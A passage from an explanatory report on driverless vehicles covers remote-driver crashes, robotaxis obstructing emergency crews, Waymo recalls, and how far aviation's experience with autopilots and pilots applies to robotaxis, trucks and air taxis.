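Remote drivers can also cause crashes. Tesla's reports to NHTSA describe two in Austin. In July 2025 one of its taxis would not move forward, and a remote driver took over, steered it up a kerb and hit a metal fence at about 8 miles per hour. In January 2026 another remote driver hit a temporary barrier at a construction site at about 9 miles per hour.

Tesla's speed limit for remote driving helps explain why the crashes were minor. Neither car had passengers, but each had a safety monitor, who had requested the help. A monitor in the driver's seat with working controls could have moved the car without remote help, but Tesla's monitors in Austin often sat on the passenger side.

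It is hard to judge how risky remote driving is from two crashes without knowing how often Tesla has used it. For this reason, Markey's staff called Tesla's refusal to say how often its agents step in "especially concerning."

### Blocked ambulances and fire engines

Emergency crews have the strongest complaint about relying on remote help, because a few minutes' delay can matter to the people they are trying to reach. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies three times during the power cut when Waymo cars got in the way of the fire department.

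| Call | What the Waymo car did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Fire at the substation, first crew there at 2:20 p.m. | Blocked the street | Firefighters moved it so that other crews could get in |
| Ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. | Stopped in the ambulance's path | Staff called Waymo at 5:28 and again at 5:55; the ambulance was 40 minutes late |
| Building fire on Grant Avenue, reported at 5:32 p.m. | Blocked the whole street in front of a fire unit | Dispatchers called Waymo at 5:43; one was still on hold at 5:53 |

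The first of these happened well before requests to Waymo's agents began to back up, so the backlog wasn't the only problem. The city had also messaged robotaxi companies twice to avoid the area of the Grant Avenue fire.

Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's 911 dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's executives himself. California's new 30-second limit for answering such calls is meant to prevent these delays, and meeting it in a crisis will take more staff. Even after a call is answered, somebody still has to move the car.

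The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, cars blocked public transport, and one bus or tram was 41 minutes late. The true totals are probably higher, because staff had more urgent work than writing reports.

Fire crews had complained about driverless cars for years. The City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) shows that the city's fire department had logged about 50 written reports of interference by early August 2023, when Cruise and Waymo both operated there. Some cars had blocked fire stations or crews on their way to an emergency, and others had driven into places where firefighters were working. In Austin, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting on 1 March 2026.

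Human drivers block fire engines too, but nobody seems to count how often, so the reports can't show that driverless cars are worse per mile. They do show why driverless cars are harder to deal with. A firefighter can shout at a human driver to back up, but with a driverless car, crews first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car, and may finally have to get in and drive it themselves.

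Companies publish little about how quickly their field crews arrive. In 2023 Cruise told state regulators that it took about 14 minutes on average to deal with a car that needed collecting, and Waymo put its average at about 10 minutes. At a March 2026 hearing on the power cut, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA. Even ten minutes is too long for someone whose heart has stopped, so field crews alone aren't enough. Giving emergency crews quick access to the controls and making cars obey messages to stay away is safer.

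### When the software doesn't request help

In November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles for two faults. Some cars had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped when police used hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

Waymo counted eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. On one occasion a car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic, and drove onto the shoulder. California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing the danger to construction workers, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. It had already suspended them in May because of construction zones.

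Driverless cars have also driven into floods. One passenger had to climb out through a window (Maxwell, 2026, *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*). Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles and restricted service in severe weather.

More remote staff would do little about such errors, because an agent normally sees a scene only after the software requests help. Agents could watch every car continuously, but they would then have the same dull job as a safety monitor, with a delayed picture and no brake pedal. Better software is the lasting solution, but until a company has it, keeping its cars off the affected roads is more reliable than counting on someone to notice a mistake in time.

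### Which failures need which kind of help

| Failure | Most useful remedy | Would a driver on board have done better? |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of cars request the same confirmation | Software that needs fewer confirmations | Yes |
| Emergency services can't reach the company | More remote staff, with extra people on call | Yes, crews could speak to the driver |
| An agent gives a wrong answer | Better training, and a second agent for risky questions | Perhaps |
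| The car moves after hitting someone | Software that keeps the car still until an agent has looked | Yes |
| A fault or lost connection strands a car | Field crews | Yes, if the controls still work |
| A car blocks an ambulance | Access to the controls for emergency crews, then field crews | Yes |
| The car doesn't recognise a closed lane or a flood | Better software, and no service there until it is ready | Probably, if the driver was paying attention |

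A driver would have done better in most of these cases, but that is partly because the list includes only cases in which the software or its support failed. A list of crashes by tired or drunk drivers would favour the software just as strongly. Putting a driver in every car would keep some ambulances from being blocked, but if that person did the driving, much of the reduction in injury crashes that Waymo has reported would probably disappear.

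Putting a person on board is easier to justify when a company knows about a specific weakness and can't yet fix it. A safety monitor on a school route in Austin would have known which mistake to look for and when it was likely. That job is much easier than watching all day for an unknown failure. The monitor could leave once the software had handled enough stopped buses correctly.

An attendant who never drives would have helped less, because most of these problems required someone to move the car. An attendant trained to drive slowly when the system fails, like those on the Docklands Light Railway, could move a stuck car out of a junction. But a few attendants stationed in each district could reach only a few cars at a time in a city-wide failure.

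## How far aircraft experience applies to road vehicles

Airliners have had autopilots for decades and still carry two pilots. People who doubt that cars can do without drivers often point this out. They argue that if automation hasn't replaced pilots in the sky, which is a much simpler place than a street, it is unlikely to replace drivers.

Autocar's *Autopilot* describes car executives who argued that cars should be able to drive themselves because airliners had flown on autopilot for decades. Tony Henley, an avionics engineer, replied that airliners are automated but not autonomous, since it is illegal to fly even a drone without a human in control.

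Two former NTSB chairmen also disagree. Christopher Hart thinks aviation shows how hard it is to remove the human operator. Mark Rosenker became a strong supporter of autonomous vehicles largely because of how automation had worked in commercial aviation, according to FleetOwner's *Looking through the NTSB safety lens* (2015).

### Hart's argument

Hart, who chaired the NTSB from 2015 to 2017, has made the sceptical argument in most detail. In *Driverless Motor Vehicles* (2021), he wrote that airliners keep their pilots because designers can't satisfactorily say what will happen if the automation fails or if it meets circumstances that nobody anticipated. He considered unforeseen circumstances much more likely to be the problem. Investigators had not traced any US commercial accident to a breakdown of the automation, though he noted that pilots might have caught some breakdowns in time.

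Hart, in *Self Driving Safety Steps Into The Unknown*, used "graceful exit" for a safe way out that the automation can find without help. His best example is an airliner that crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, in 1989, after an engine burst and disabled all three hydraulic systems. The pilots reached the airport but could not land safely. Engineers later developed automation that could have landed the damaged aircraft. Hart thinks they could probably also write software to repeat Sullenberger's landing on the Hudson, but only because they now know what happened. If the bird strike had made an engine burst, the aircraft might have handled quite differently.

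This is a good argument against assuming that software will cope with anything. But pilots sometimes fail too, as the Air France crash showed, so the useful comparison is how often each fails. Hart recognises that people can be both the least reliable part of a system and the most adaptable.

His forecasts for cars have held up less well. In *Fully Autonomous Cars Are Unlikely, Says America's Top Transportation Safety Official* (MIT Technology Review, 2016), he said he was not confident that complete automation would ever arrive. Five years later he expected that the public probably wouldn't accept widespread use of driverless cars until designers had answered his two questions. Waymo now runs a large driverless taxi service, although its cars still meet situations they can't handle. He was more accurate about public opinion, since most Americans remain uncomfortable with driverless cars.

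In *Keep the Driver in Driverless Cars*, Sadek (2024) also looks to aviation, because it is highly automated and the public trusts it. Sadek, a law professor, supports automated vehicles but worries that the public will reject them. But passengers may trust airlines because there are pilots on board or because airliners so rarely crash, and keeping a driver in an automated car would give passengers only the first of these reasons to trust it.

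### Casner, Hutchins and Norman

Steve Casner, Edwin Hutchins and the design researcher Don Norman used aviation to make a narrower argument in *The challenges of partially automated driving* (2016), warning that a car that does most of the driving gives its driver a false sense of security. Norman (2016), summarising the paper, wrote that automation is most dangerous when it does most of the job, and called the legal requirement for drivers to be ready to take over "very misguided".

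In a 2014 talk, *The Human Side of Automation*, Norman described himself as "a fan of the completely automated automobile" and said the danger lay in the transition to it. Until cars are fully automated, he would have the driver keep deciding where to turn and how fast to go, while the car does the precise steering and braking. Pilots already work this way when they dial a new heading into the autopilot.

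Hart and Norman start from much the same accidents but disagree about driverless cars. Which of them is right depends on how flying differs from driving.

### Whether the vehicle can stop

Unlike an aircraft in flight, a car can usually stop within seconds. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* concludes that a car's computers need to keep working after a fault only until the car reaches a safe place, so they can be simpler and cheaper than an airliner's. This is the strongest reason to doubt that an airliner's need for a pilot means a robotaxi needs a driver.

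Hart objects that pulling over or stopping in the lane may not be the safest choice, and that a human driver might think of a better one. The Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian while pulling over is a clear example. But a robotaxi can still hurt fewer people than human drivers do if its response to failures is usually safe, as stopping on a city street is.

Stopping is more dangerous on a motorway, especially for a heavy truck just beyond a bend, so trucks benefit less than taxis do from being able to stop.

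### Three seconds in a car, minutes in an aircraft

At 100 kilometres per hour, a car travels 27.8 metres every second. If the driver needs three seconds to take over, the car covers about 83 metres in that time.

Three seconds is a reasonable takeover time for an experiment. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, cite a study in which young drivers with nothing else to do took an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. They also calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers recorded by four manufacturers, but those drivers were presumably trained testers who expected trouble. Norman allows at least ten seconds because he includes the time to notice the problem and work out what is happening. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 278 metres in ten seconds.

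An airliner that starts falling from 35,000 feet at 10,000 feet per minute, roughly as Air France 447 did, would hit the sea after three and a half minutes, 70 times as long as the driver's three seconds. Crews who reacted badly at first have survived because they had this much height. Stanton and Marsden, in *From Fly-by-Wire to Drive-by-Wire*, describe a China Airlines 747 whose autopilot hid a growing loss of control after an engine lost power. The aircraft fell from 41,000 feet to 9,500 before the crew regained control.

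But pilots have less time to make a good decision than they have before impact. The Air France pilot made his first serious mistake within ten seconds. Pilots close to the ground may also have only seconds.

Even so, the comparison does little to support keeping a driver as a backup. If trained pilots with minutes to spare sometimes fail, ordinary drivers with seconds will probably fail more often. A car braking hard on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, stops from 100 kilometres per hour in about 55 metres. If the software detects a problem and brakes at once, the car stops in less distance than it would cover while waiting three seconds for a driver. A driver is more useful when the software misses the problem, but then the driver gets no alert and must already be watching the road.

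### How predictable the surroundings are

Driving is harder to automate than routine flying. AVweb's *Autopilots*, written after the first fatal crash involving Tesla Autopilot, contrasts an airliner following a radio signal to a flat, empty runway with a car that has to detect a truck that might turn across its path. An attentive driver may sense that the truck is about to move. Airliners also have air traffic controllers to keep them apart, a service that cars lack.

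Hart adds that aircraft simulators are realistic enough to replace much real-world testing, but America's 4 million miles of roads vary so much that companies have to test automated cars on the streets. He accepts that some of these tests will end in crashes.

This difference supports Hart's argument, because a more varied world produces more situations that nobody foresaw. But the argument is weaker now than it was in 2017, because Waymo's cars have driven 271 million miles among pedestrians, cyclists and bad drivers with far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. A robotaxi may also meet more awkward situations in a day than an airliner meets in months, so its engineers find out sooner what it can't do.

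While developing Vahana, a small air taxi meant to fly without a pilot, Acubed argued that aircraft meet few hazards and can avoid them by climbing or descending, but that the consequences of a crash are usually worse than on the road. It also argued that a safety pilot would find it even harder than a driver to stay alert, because so little happens in flight.

Air taxis could also make the sky more complicated. Amy Pritchett, an aerospace professor and former director of NASA's aviation safety programme, compares the problem to a shopping mall with self-driving cars moving in all directions and no lanes or rules of the road. Aerospace America's *Remote piloting through crowded skies looms large for air taxi developers* reports that she and other experts still think highly automated, remotely piloted aircraft could be safer than self-driving cars.

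### Trained crews and ordinary drivers

Airline pilots learn how their automation works before they use it, and many return to a simulator every six months. Most car owners get no training and may never open the manual. *What Do We Tell the Drivers?* (Casner and Hutchins, 2019) argued for minimum training standards for people who use partially automated cars. In Jalopnik's *Automation Transformed How Pilots Fly Planes*, Casner said he saw "assumptions" and didn't see carmakers doing the training that aviation had done.

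Software updates make this worse. Pilots generally retrain when a manufacturer makes more than minor changes to an airliner's software. But a carmaker can change a driver-assistance system's behavior overnight and leave the owner to discover the change while driving.

Pilots' record of taking over from automation is therefore close to the best that can be expected of ordinary drivers. Professional safety monitors fall between the two groups, because a company can train them, test them and limit their hours.

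Drivers' attention also wanders without any automation. Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who now studies autonomous systems, measured people's brain activity while they drove a simulator themselves for four hours. On average, it dropped after about 20 minutes, according to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026). Partial automation adds to a weakness that drivers already have, so its results should be compared with those of real drivers, who are often distracted.

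### Lives at stake and the cost of a crew

One crash can kill everyone on an airliner, while most car crashes involve only a few people. An airline therefore has more reason to pay for protection against a very rare failure, and it can spread the cost over many more passengers.

The median US airline pilot earned $232,140 a year in May 2025, according to official figures in Wagedex's *Airline Pilots, Copilots, and Flight Engineers Salary*. CollegeGrad's *Airline and Commercial Pilots* puts pilots' flying time at about 75 hours a month, or 900 a year, so each pilot costs about $258 per flight hour. Passenger attendants, a category that excludes flight attendants, earned a median of $37,720 a year in Wagedex's figures for the same month, or about $18 an hour for a full-time job of 2,080 hours a year.

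Suppose the airliner has 180 seats and is 85% full, and the taxi carries passengers for half of the attendant's paid time.

| Vehicle and crew | Wages per hour with passengers on board | Passengers | Wages per passenger per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner with two pilots | $516 | 153 | $3.37 |
| Taxi with one attendant | $36 | 1 | $36 |
| Taxi with one attendant | $36 | 2 | $18 |

The attendant costs each passenger about five to eleven times as much as two highly paid pilots do. If the car always carried two passengers, the attendant would still cost nearly three times as much. These figures leave out benefits and training, which would raise both costs, but even doubling the pilots' cost would leave it below $7.

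On a two-hour flight, the pilots' wages come to about $7 per passenger. On a 20-minute taxi ride with one passenger, the attendant's wages come to about $12, which could easily be more than half the fare.

Small air taxis are more like cars, because only a few passengers share the cost of the pilot. The median commercial pilot outside the airlines earned $122,670 in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If such a pilot flew 900 hours a year and always carried four passengers, the wages would come to about $34 per passenger per hour. This helps explain why companies such as Wisk want to remove the pilot from an air taxi long before anyone removes both pilots from an airliner.

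Keeping two pilots can make sense for an airline even if the benefit is small, while an attendant or monitor in every taxi would have to prevent a lot of harm to be worth the money. This difference in cost doesn't show whether a person makes the vehicle safer.

### Software shared by a whole fleet

With both aircraft and robotaxis, one bad software release can affect a whole fleet, as the 2025 Airbus fault showed, but the maker can often correct it within days.

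Hart expects cars to have more trouble than aircraft because their software changes more often and varies more between makers. Each update could introduce a fault or give an attacker a way in. Henley said nobody can alter a Boeing 777's flight control software over the internet, whereas cars need to communicate with the outside world.

A person on board gives some protection against a shared fault, if they can recognise it and have working controls. Releasing new software to a few cars first would often protect people more cheaply. So this difference mostly supports stricter control of updates.

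### Reporting and certification

Hart thinks airlines became safe partly because they don't compete on safety. They share what went wrong, and the US airline fatality rate fell by 80% in the about twenty years to 2017. Carmakers advertise their safety, so they have less reason to help a rival. The seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey how often their remote agents help, which fits this pattern, although Waymo does publish its crash figures. Hart suggests setting minimum standards for all companies and letting them compete on how well and how cheaply they meet them.

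Aircraft and road vehicles differ even more in certification. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* puts US road deaths at about 500 per billion vehicle hours, or some 36,500 a year. The FAA's target for fly-by-wire failures is one per billion hours. If road deaths occurred at that rate, the same amount of driving would kill about 73 people a year.

No company could prove that rate by driving. Showing it with 95% confidence would take a fleet about three billion hours without a fatal failure. At an average of 15 miles per hour, that is 45 billion miles, which would take Waymo more than 200 years at its February 2026 pace. Aircraft makers instead analyse and test the parts, and add backups so that no single fault can cause a fatal failure. That works well for broken hardware, but less well for software that works as designed in a situation its designers misjudged, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX,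 which had passed certification.

Streetsblog's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026) uses aviation to argue for better regulation and does not call for a driver on board. It describes a proposal from the campaign group Families for Safe Streets, under which regulators would approve automated vehicles only if they were at least ten times safer than human drivers on average and no worse in any set of conditions they operate in. The group also wants independent crash investigations and an industry fund that would pay victims up to a limit without requiring proof of fault.

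By Waymo's own figures, its cars would pass the first test for serious injuries, with a 95% reduction (20 times safer), but fail it for all injuries, with an 82% reduction (between five and six times safer). The proposal would need to specify which measure counts. It could also block a car that is five times safer than human drivers, leaving its passengers to travel with those drivers. A very high bar does less harm in aviation, where the existing service is already extremely safe. Better reporting and independent investigation seem easier to justify, because they don't require anyone to wait for a safer car.

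### Do pilots stay only because of rules and custom?

Some pilots and aviation writers think the comparison with airliners is misleading because law and habit keep pilots in the cockpit. Plane & Pilot's *Plane News* argues that the technology for pilotless cargo and passenger flights already exists and that airlines will eventually use it to save money. AVweb described an automatic flight by a small Diamond aircraft and said the remaining work was largely "filling in the regulatory boxes".

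US rules require at least two pilots in an airliner, so their presence doesn't prove that the aircraft needs them. The rules also prevent airlines from gathering evidence that might justify a change. Greg Feith, a former NTSB investigator, told a 2025 conference, "You cannot delegate pilot-in-command authority to automation," according to Aerospace America (2025). His statement is a view about who should hold authority, and regulators could decide otherwise, as NHTSA did when it told Google that software could count as a car's driver.

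But custom did not keep flight engineers in the cockpit once regulators accepted that two pilots could manage the work. Airlines also have a large incentive to challenge the rules, since the number of US airline pilots multiplied by their average pay gives a wage bill of about $30 billion a year. Cargo airlines have no passengers to reassure, yet their large jets still carry two pilots. The Air Current reported in 2022 that FedEx and the helicopter maker Sikorsky were testing single-pilot flight on a small cargo aircraft.

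The European study of smaller crews is better evidence for keeping pilots than custom is. The researchers could not show that one pilot alone in cruise would be as safe as two, and leaving one pilot alone is a much smaller change than removing both. An uneventful automatic flight doesn't show what would happen during a fire or after an engine bursts.

Airliners probably still have pilots because of rules, custom, technical difficulty and the small saving per passenger from removing them. In the example above, removing one pilot would save each passenger about $1.70 an hour. A robotaxi company faces different rules and would save much more per passenger by removing the driver, and its vehicles can stop. The fact that airliners still have pilots is therefore weak evidence that taxis need drivers.

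### Which lessons carry over

People who cite aviation often treat three separate claims as one: that partial automation makes it hard for a person to take over, that new automation brings new kinds of failure, and that a person must therefore stay on board. The evidence for these claims differs by type of vehicle.

| Vehicle | Are takeovers hard? | Are there new kinds of failure? | Must a person stay on board? |
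|---|---|---|---|
| Car with driver assistance | Yes, probably more than in aircraft | Yes | Yes, because the system depends on a driver |
| Driverless taxi | Yes, for safety monitors during testing | Yes | No, where it has a good safety record |
| Driverless truck | Yes, for safety monitors during testing | Yes | Not yet clear |
| Pilotless air taxi | Yes, for a safety pilot or someone supervising from the ground | Yes | Not yet clear, but the case is stronger than for taxis |

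Of the lessons from aircraft, the difficulty of taking over from automation applies best to road vehicles, because it comes from how people behave when they have little to do. It applies most to driver assistance, whose users have less training than pilots and less time to react. A robotaxi with no driver avoids the problem on board, which supports Norman's view that full automation can be safer than partial automation.

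New kinds of failure have appeared in every vehicle that engineers have automated. In the 1990s, Stanton and Marsden expected that drivers would confuse modes, lose skills and rely on equipment beyond its limits. They also noted that early ground-proximity warnings in aircraft produced many false alarms. False alarms later led Uber's engineers to delay their test car's braking.

A vehicle without an operator can still crash because of other people's mistakes. In *What Can Self-Driving Cars Learn From Aviation?*, Hart describes an airport train in Miami that crashed in 2008 because of a maintenance error, with no operator on board. He also describes a 2009 crash on the Washington Metro, in which the control system stopped detecting a train. An alarm sounded in the control centre, but staff largely ignored that alarm because it went off several hundred times a day. The train behind sped up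 and hit the undetected train, killing nine people. Staff monitoring driverless cars from a remote centre could also come to ignore alerts if the software raised too many.

Cummings says that many people died in the 1980s and 1990s before aviation learned how to combine pilots and computers, and points to a rise in accidents in those years. The graph she cites covers many kinds of accidents, including those on military and private flights, so it can't show how many automation caused. Airliner accident rates kept falling over the longer term as the technology improved, which suggests that new failures are a reason for caution, but not for giving up on automation.

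The claim that a person must stay on board applies least well to road vehicles. It doesn't follow from the other two claims, since the fact that people find it hard to take over is also a reason not to rely on them. Driverless taxis are the clearest counterexample, at least on the streets where Waymo has built up its record. Driverless trains and lifts are also counterexamples, although they run on closed tracks and in shafts.

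Trucks fall between taxis and aircraft. Motorways have fewer pedestrians and junctions than city streets, but a truck is harder to stop than a taxi and can do more damage. When Heavy Duty Trucking asked Hart about trucks, he was still uneasy about sharing the road with driverless vehicles. Aurora's driverless trucks had covered about 440,000 miles by June 2026. Large trucks in the US are involved in a fatal crash roughly once every 60 million miles, so Aurora's trucks haven't yet driven far enough to tell whether they are safer or more dangerous than trucks with drivers.

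Pilotless air taxis most closely resemble the aircraft in Hart's argument. They can't stop in mid-air, and none has a record of passenger service that might answer his doubts. Their short, fixed routes should make surprises rarer than on an airline network, and a landing site may be only minutes away. Acubed planned to have people on the ground check the aircraft, monitor the flights and talk to air traffic control, while the aircraft avoided hazards by itself. That would work only if the aircraft could also land safely after losing contact with the people on the ground, which its makers would have to demonstrate before it carried passengers.
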